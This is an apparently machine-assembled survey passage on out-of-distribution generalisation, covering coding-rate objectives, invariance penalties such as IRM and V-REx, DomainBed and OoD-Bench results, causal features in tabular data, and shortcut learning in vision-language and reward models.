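A well-organised representation might seem likely to support stable predictions. Maximal coding rate reduction is a training objective that rewards such organisation: features should spread out over the dataset as a whole but stay compact within each class. For a representation $f$ of unit length, let $M$ be the average of $f(X)f(X)^\top$ over all the data and $M_y$ its average within class $y$, which has frequency $p_y$. The objective is to maximise

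$$J=\tfrac12\log\det(I+aM)-\sum_y\tfrac{p_y}{2}\log\det(I+aM_y),$$

where $a$ is larger when the features have to be stored more precisely. The first term approximates the cost of coding the whole dataset and the second the cost of coding each class separately. At the best solutions, the classes lie in perpendicular subspaces.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, show that this geometry can be nearly perfect while almost every prediction is wrong. In their model, a stable bit always equals the label and an unstable bit disagrees with it with probability $\delta$. Either bit can be coded as one of two perpendicular vectors. The stable bit achieves the highest possible value of $J$, and the unstable bit falls short of it by

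$$\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\tfrac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\Big).$$

This gap is the same for $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $a=8$ and $\delta=1\%$, it is 0.511 for the stable bit and 0.477 for the unstable one. If the relation reverses, so that $\delta=99\%$, the two classes swap places but remain well separated. The gap for the unstable bit is therefore still 0.477, even though a classifier fitted in training errs 99% of the time.

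For any fixed number of training environments, Zhou and colleagues can make the gap arbitrarily small and the test error arbitrarily close to 100%, even though every test input can also occur in training. If all four combinations of bits occur in training, every representation that exactly maximises $J$ still has zero test error in their model. But if the unstable bit always agrees with the label in training, it also maximises $J$, and it fails completely when that relationship is reversed.

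Adding an invariance condition to the geometry does not help. By analogy with IRM, Zhou and colleagues require a single linear transformation of the representation to maximise $J$ in every environment. For the unstable bit, any transformation that keeps the two vectors perpendicular and of unit length maximises $J$ whatever the value of $\delta$, so the condition does not exclude the bit. IRM would exclude it if $\delta$ differed between training environments.

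They also trained an image network from scratch on the waterbird data with this objective. Its accuracy on test images whose background did not match the bird was 46.8% overall and 10.9% for waterbirds on land. These figures do not separate the effect of the objective from that of training a large network on a small dataset.

A guarantee would need a limit on how much the representation shifts. If its distribution within class $y$ changes by at most $\rho_y$ in total variation distance, the error of any fixed classifier changes by at most $\sum_y p_y\rho_y$. In the reversal from 1% to 99%, this distance is 0.98 for both classes, so the bound allows almost any error.

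### Which assumptions training data can test

| Assumption | What training data can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Entropy and accuracy of each representation | Whether the simplest accurate one is stable, and whether stable features keep to their training range |
| Sparsity | Whether a rule with few features fits | Whether the relevant features keep a similar joint distribution |
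| Reference model's errors | Which examples the model gets wrong | Whether it relied on an unstable feature |
| Auxiliary variable | Which relations change with the variable | Whether it exposes every unstable feature and adds nothing to the stable ones |
| Geometry | The coding value and the best transformations | Whether each region of the representation keeps its label |

The geometric criterion can be tested completely on training data, but it does not guarantee stable predictions. Every assumption that does give a guarantee includes a claim about the test environment or about which features are stable. That claim has to come from knowledge of the application, as does the bound on causal coefficients that Kostin and colleagues require.

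Unlabelled inputs from the environment where the model will be used would help test some of these assumptions. For example, they can show whether the features in a learned sparse rule have shifted, but not whether the unknown features of the true rule have. An auxiliary variable allows a partial test without new data. If the variable divides the data into groups and no useful feature keeps the same relation to the label across them, at least one assumption is wrong.

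*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes two checks for constructed environments. The first requires at least one input feature to carry 0.05 nats or more of information about the environment (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Every dataset in the paper passed, with a value of at least 0.396 nats. The second compares how much information the label carries about the environment with how much an ERM model's predictions carry. Similar amounts suggest that the environment affects the label only through the inputs.

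Neither check shows that the environments are enough to identify the unstable features. If Colored MNIST consists of one bit for shape and one for colour, each bit has the same distribution in both environments, so neither alone carries information about the environment. The first check would reject these environments, although they are enough to identify shape as the stable feature. The second check would pass even for a model that uses only colour, because both amounts of information are zero.

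## What benchmarks and field data show

Training data cannot confirm the assumptions behind an invariance method, so researchers test these methods on held-out environments. On most standard benchmarks, the methods do about as well as ERM. The implications for strong shifts depend on how the researchers chose each method's settings and which shifts the benchmarks contain.

### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

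Every invariance penalty has a weight that the user must set before seeing the environment where the predictor will be used. Users usually choose it by holding back part of the training data and picking the weight that gives the highest accuracy on that part. In Colored MNIST, this procedure selects the wrong weight because the colour rule scores higher than the digit rule on the held-back images. The best weight therefore appears to be zero, which reduces the method to ERM.

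The same problem arises within a single training run. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), when saved versions of a network had high validation accuracy, they often did badly on the test set. The paper attributes this largely to the unstable feature, which is as useful in the validation set as in the training set.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper compares three such rules, and the table gives each rule's assumption and the resulting accuracy on the paper's version of Colored MNIST.

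| Data used to choose settings | Assumption | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of every training environment | Test data resemble training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | All environments are random draws from one source | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Test environment | Labelled test data are available in advance | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

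IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row, whose procedure Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way to compare methods. Leaving out one environment at a time works poorly here because each run has only two training environments. That leaves one for training, and no invariance penalty can tell colour from shape within a single environment.

IRMv1 and V-REx achieved their well-known successes on Colored MNIST with settings tuned on the test environment. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test data may leak even under the field's current evaluation protocol.

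### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. Its first release, in 2020, covered nine methods and seven image datasets.

1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. Train with 20 random settings, using 80% of the data from each environment and keeping 20% for choosing among the settings.
3. Choose a setting by each of the three rules and measure its accuracy in the held-out environment.
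4. Repeat with every other environment held out, and average the results.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports a comparison across seven datasets that required training 45,900 networks. No method beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one percentage point under any of the rules used to choose hyperparameters. Tuning on the test environment helped invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST but not elsewhere. With that tuning, IRM averaged 69.0% over the other six datasets, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

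ERM also outperformed the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, or random changes to the training images. On the photographic datasets, they cropped and flipped images, varied the colours and turned 10% of images grey. The colour changes discourage a network from relying on colour, so ERM benefited somewhat from the researchers' own knowledge of which features are unstable. They note that other methods might gain from the same techniques.

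DomainBed's Colored MNIST score is an average over three held-out environments, in which colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. If the 90% environment is held out, ERM learns the colour rule and should score 10%. If either of the others is held out, the training data include the 90% environment, so colour is wrong about half the time overall, and ERM should learn the digit rule and score 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53.3%, close to ERM's actual 52.0%.

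With settings chosen on training data, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, which suggests that they all failed the one test that required extrapolation. Krueger and colleagues report a similar score for V-REx under this protocol, 52.1%.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to these three. If colour agrees with the label 70% of the time there, accuracy in the worst environment stays far below the typical accuracy. If colour disagrees 80% of the time, most of the gap closes, because colour is then a worse predictor in training than the digit rule, which has 25% error. When the environment with 90% disagreement is held out, colour's average training error is 20% in the first case and 37% in the second. A benchmark can therefore hold out a strong reversal without testing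 extrapolation, if a training environment has a similar reversal.

### New kinds of input and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, suggest that two kinds of shift explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. In a diversity shift, the test data contain feature values that never occurred in training, such as a new drawing style. In a correlation shift, the feature values are familiar but their relation to the label has changed. If $z$ stands for the unstable features and $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions, the sizes of the two shifts are

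$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

The set $S$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $T$ contains those that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift each range from 0 to 1. In the original Colored MNIST, both colours occur in every environment, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is 0.1 between the two training environments and 0.75 between the pooled training data and the test data.

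Ye and colleagues estimated these quantities for real images by training a network to recognise which environment an image and its label came from, then comparing the distributions of the features it learned. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominated in PACS, OfficeHome (pictures of everyday objects), Terra Incognita (the camera-trap photographs) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals). Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST and two photographic datasets.

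The table combines the DomainBed results for settings chosen on training data with Ye and colleagues' results on the datasets where diversity shift dominates. VLCS is a collection of photographs from four sources.

| Study | Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| | VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | – |
| | PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | – |
| | OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | – |
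| Ye and colleagues | PACS | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| | OfficeHome | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| | Terra Incognita | 42.6% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| | Camelyon17 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% |

Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ERM on these four datasets. Only three ranked above ERM, and IRM and V-REx ranked slightly below it. Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of shift. This is unsurprising for invariance penalties, which don't directly help a model handle a drawing style that is absent from every training environment.

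*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), for example, still uses the distinction. However, $D_{\text{cor}}$ measures only the size of a change, not whether it does harm. The correlation shift would be 0.15 whether colour's error rate fell from 15% to zero or rose to 30%, but the colour rule would become more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

More recent comparisons found similar results. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), most methods, including IRM and group DRO, matched ERM on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports tests on waterbirds, celebrity faces and coloured digits, where correlations do change strongly. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method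 beat ERM by 38.9, 49.5 and 6.6 points respectively, but it used unlabelled inputs from the test environment, which the methods in the earlier sections do not have.

### Whether ERM's success is a matter of the benchmarks

These results may mean that invariance methods do not work outside problems built for them. They may instead mean that most benchmarks contain no shift that would penalise reliance on unstable features, in which case ERM should outperform invariance methods. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) supports the second explanation. It starts from a pattern known as accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate on data like the training data also tend to be more accurate at test.

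A simple family of predictors in Colored MNIST shows when the pattern should appear. Suppose that a predictor follows colour on a share $k$ of images and shape on the rest. Its average training accuracy is $0.75+0.10k$. If colour is wrong with probability $c$ at test, its test accuracy is

$$0.75+(0.25-c)\,k .$$

When $c$ is below 0.25, relying more on colour raises both training and test accuracy, and test accuracy increases linearly with training accuracy across models. Above 0.25 the line slopes downward, and at $c=0.9$ each point gained in training accuracy lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. Ignoring colour therefore cannot improve a model's score on a benchmark where training and test accuracy rise together.

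Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They found that most of the widely used datasets they checked still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the work and gives a medical example of the kind of shift these datasets lack. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on such images but misses undiagnosed patients.

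Even a benchmark that shows the pattern overall may contain images on which it reverses. Suppose the colour rule mislabels 5% of the images in four fifths of a test set and 90% in the remaining fifth. It scores 78% overall, beating the digit rule's 75%, but only 10% on that last fifth.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse. They found groups of related images with this pattern, some covering more than half of the test set. Such a search could find small groups by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a coherent group that covers half the test set.

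These findings explain why ERM and invariance methods tie on many benchmarks, but they don't show that invariance methods would outperform ERM on better ones. On DomainBed's Colored MNIST, the correlation between color and label did reverse, and the invariance methods still failed when their settings were chosen using training data. Benchmarks selected because ERM fails on them also can't show how common such failures are in practice. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change correlations without a researcher designing the change. Londschien's taxi data from April 2020 are an example.

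### Causal features in tabular data

The features a model uses are easier to identify in tables than in images, because table columns have names. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used this to test the causal argument directly. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with training and test data from different groups, places or periods. For each task, they grouped the columns by their relation to the label, drawing on published research and advice from a medical practitioner.

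In the diabetes task, for example, the environments differ by race. Education, past smoking, sex and marital status count as causal. The broader "arguably causal" set includes the causal features and adds diet, exercise and obesity, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change because of a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease count as anti-causal, since diabetes contributes to them.

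| Task | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, from boosted trees to neural networks, and selected among them by validation accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every column had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test environments, within the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal columns came next, and those trained on the causal columns came last.

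Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments either. The drop was significantly smaller with all columns than with the causal ones in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal columns only in hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority label. The arguably causal set is the fairer comparison, because the causal columns were often too few to support useful predictions, and in seven tasks the models that used them essentially predicted the majority label. In 15 tasks, the accuracy drop with the arguably causal set was indistinguishable from the drop with all columns.

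Adding effects of the label to the causal columns improved test accuracy in all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects. One would expect the opposite under strong shifts, since effects are the standard example of unstable features.

In the eight tasks with enough training environments to test IRM, REx and similar methods, none of these methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal columns. Nastl and Hardt chose the methods' settings by accuracy in the training environments, the same rule that hid IRM's advantage in DomainBed. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks.

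To guard against mistakes in sorting the columns, they trained about 460,000 more models with individual columns moved or with random subsets of columns. The main result changed in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in new environments rose when they removed the column for the skill being tested, although that skill is clearly a cause of a correct answer.

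Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory is sound but that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. Their simulations also indicate that causal features predict best only when the shift is strong. As a possible explanation for ERM's success, they state that if every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier is the same in all of them. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but not in general. In Colored MNIST, the environments are also positive reweightings of one another, but the weights depend on the label, and the best classifier changes.

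Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not test what the theory predicts. For the three tasks where using all columns helped most, they measured how much each column's relation to the outcome changed between environments. Many of the columns labelled causal had the largest changes, including race and place of birth in the income task, while many of the others barely changed. Either the causal labels were wrong or hidden causes affected both the columns and the outcome. A model with all the columns could then use non-causal columns that happened to be stable.

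They add a simulation in which the label is $y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ contains the non-causal ones. Training uses $s=1$. If there is a single non-causal feature with $b=1$, and all the variables are independent with variance 1, the squared errors are

$$1+(1-s)^2\ \text{ with both features},\qquad 1+s^2\ \text{ with } x \text{ alone}.$$

| $s$ at test | Both features | Causal feature only |
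|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The non-causal feature has to lose half its effect before dropping it pays off. (The equation actually makes $r$ a cause of $y$ whose effect changes, so the simulation illustrates unstable features better than non-causal ones.)

The reply explains the result, but the result still matters in practice, because if experts with access to the research literature cannot identify the stable columns, a practitioner would also struggle to do so. Nastl and Hardt leave it to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods help. They suggest some candidate tasks, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, predicting hospital mortality after a change of records system, and identifying wild animals in camera-trap photographs.

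### Tests that control the shift

An experiment that varies the unstable feature by a known amount avoids much of the dispute over benchmarks. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a task in which colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ at test. As $p$ rose from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's test accuracy fell to 14%, while a predictor given only shape stayed near 85%. This measures the harm that reversing a correlation can do, but it doesn't test whether a method can identify the stable feature, because shape was selected in advance.

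Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics*, used invariance methods to train models on two mildly different environments, then tested them under larger shifts. They turned MNIST digits into simulated blocks of soft material, with each digit up to $s$ times as stiff as its surroundings. The models had to predict how much energy a block stores when stretched. The two training environments had $s=100$ and $s=90$.

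One experiment used test environments with $s=75$ and $s=50$, where the digit barely deforms, so the relation between image and energy hardly changes. A second used $s=25$ and $s=10$, where the digit deforms and the relation changes too. The training data contain no sign of this change, so it is a new direction of shift, even though the same number $s$ controls it.

In a third experiment, the researchers selected examples to make a block's total stiffness an unstable feature. Total stiffness rose with stored energy in 9,800 training examples and fell with it, less strongly, in 200 others. The researchers then tested on samples where the negative relation was stronger and on an unselected sample.

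Yuan and colleagues ran each experiment on digits and on letters. In most cases, IRM, REx and a method that aligns gradients across environments did better than ERM. They still see a need for methods that cope with several kinds of shift.

Large pretrained models add a further complication because their users can't fully control what the models learned before fine-tuning. Grunenwald and colleagues tested an invariance penalty with such a model in a controlled text experiment, and IRMv1 beat ERM when the shortcut reversed. However, they kept the language model fixed and applied the penalty only to a linear classifier. Fine-tuning the whole network would make it easier to memorise the training examples, and the penalty loses its effect once they are memorised.

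In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers changed the training data instead of adding a penalty. They fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion. They raised the share of fine-tuning examples with misleading cues from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps, and tested the models on kinds of cue absent from fine-tuning. As the share rose, accuracy improved on test examples with misleading cues but fell on those without them. The paper suggests that the models may have learned new shortcuts, such as treating a cue as misleading even when it is not.

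Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, can also learn shortcuts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests this with an odd-one-out task on lists of five foods. If every training example contains four fruits and one other food, a reward model can learn to prefer whatever is not a fruit. In a list of four vegetables and a dessert, nothing is a fruit, so that rule should be right only one time in five. Models trained only on the original category often did no better.

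The paper's method learned the intended rule, but it needed unlabelled examples from the new category. The test also makes the shortcut uninformative without reversing it, so the accuracy of a model that relies on the shortcut drops to chance but not below it.

### Measuring invariance beyond the training environments

Test accuracy depends on the particular test environment, so several researchers have proposed measuring invariance itself. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, define a score for a representation $\Phi$. Take the inputs from environment $e$, give each the expected label that its features would have in environment $e'$, and call the average $q_\Phi(e,e')$. If $\Phi$ is invariant, this equals the true average label in $e$, which is $q_\Phi(e,e)$. The score compares the differences with those for the unchanged input:

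$$Q_\Phi=\frac{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_\Phi(e,e')-q_\Phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_{\text{input}}(e,e')-q_{\text{input}}(e,e)\big)^2}.$$

ERM scores 1 and an invariant representation scores 0. Tang and Liu point out that a constant representation can also score 0, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

A more serious weakness of the score is that it compares only averages. In Colored MNIST with equally common labels, errors in the two classes cancel and every average is one half, so the score is zero divided by zero. Estimating the score is also a problem, because Tang and Liu's estimator uses one shared predictor for all environments and reweights the inputs of one environment to match another's. With exact weights and unlimited data, the two averages then agree for any predictor, including one that uses only colour, so any difference between them in a finite sample is estimation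 error.

A score computed on training environments would not guarantee the same result on new ones. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many methods learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not on unseen ones. Lower invariance on the unseen environments was associated with higher error. In other cases, invariance increased on both the training and unseen environments, but the representation lost information needed to classify the unseen images.

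Jalaldoust and colleagues calculate how badly a classifier could do in unobserved environments. The user draws a causal diagram and marks which mechanisms may change. The method searches for the worst test distribution that fits both the diagram and the training data. If only the colour mechanism in Colored MNIST may change, a classifier that uses only colour has a worst-case error of 100%, which occurs when colour always predicts the wrong label. The error of a classifier that uses only the digit's shape stays at 25%.

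The same search can guide training. Each round adds data from the worst environment found so far and trains a new classifier to minimise the largest risk over the collection. By the third round, the collection contains opposite relations between colour and label, so colour no longer helps. The result depends on the diagram. If the label noise can also change but the user has not marked it as changeable, the calculated worst-case risk is too low.

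Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models with the same accuracy may work differently, one of them fragile, and that inspecting their internal mechanisms could reveal this before a shift does. But inspection faces the same problem as training. In their example, all the doctors in a translation model's data are men and all the men are doctors. A unit inside the model that responds to every one of them could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no sentence from the training data can distinguish the two.
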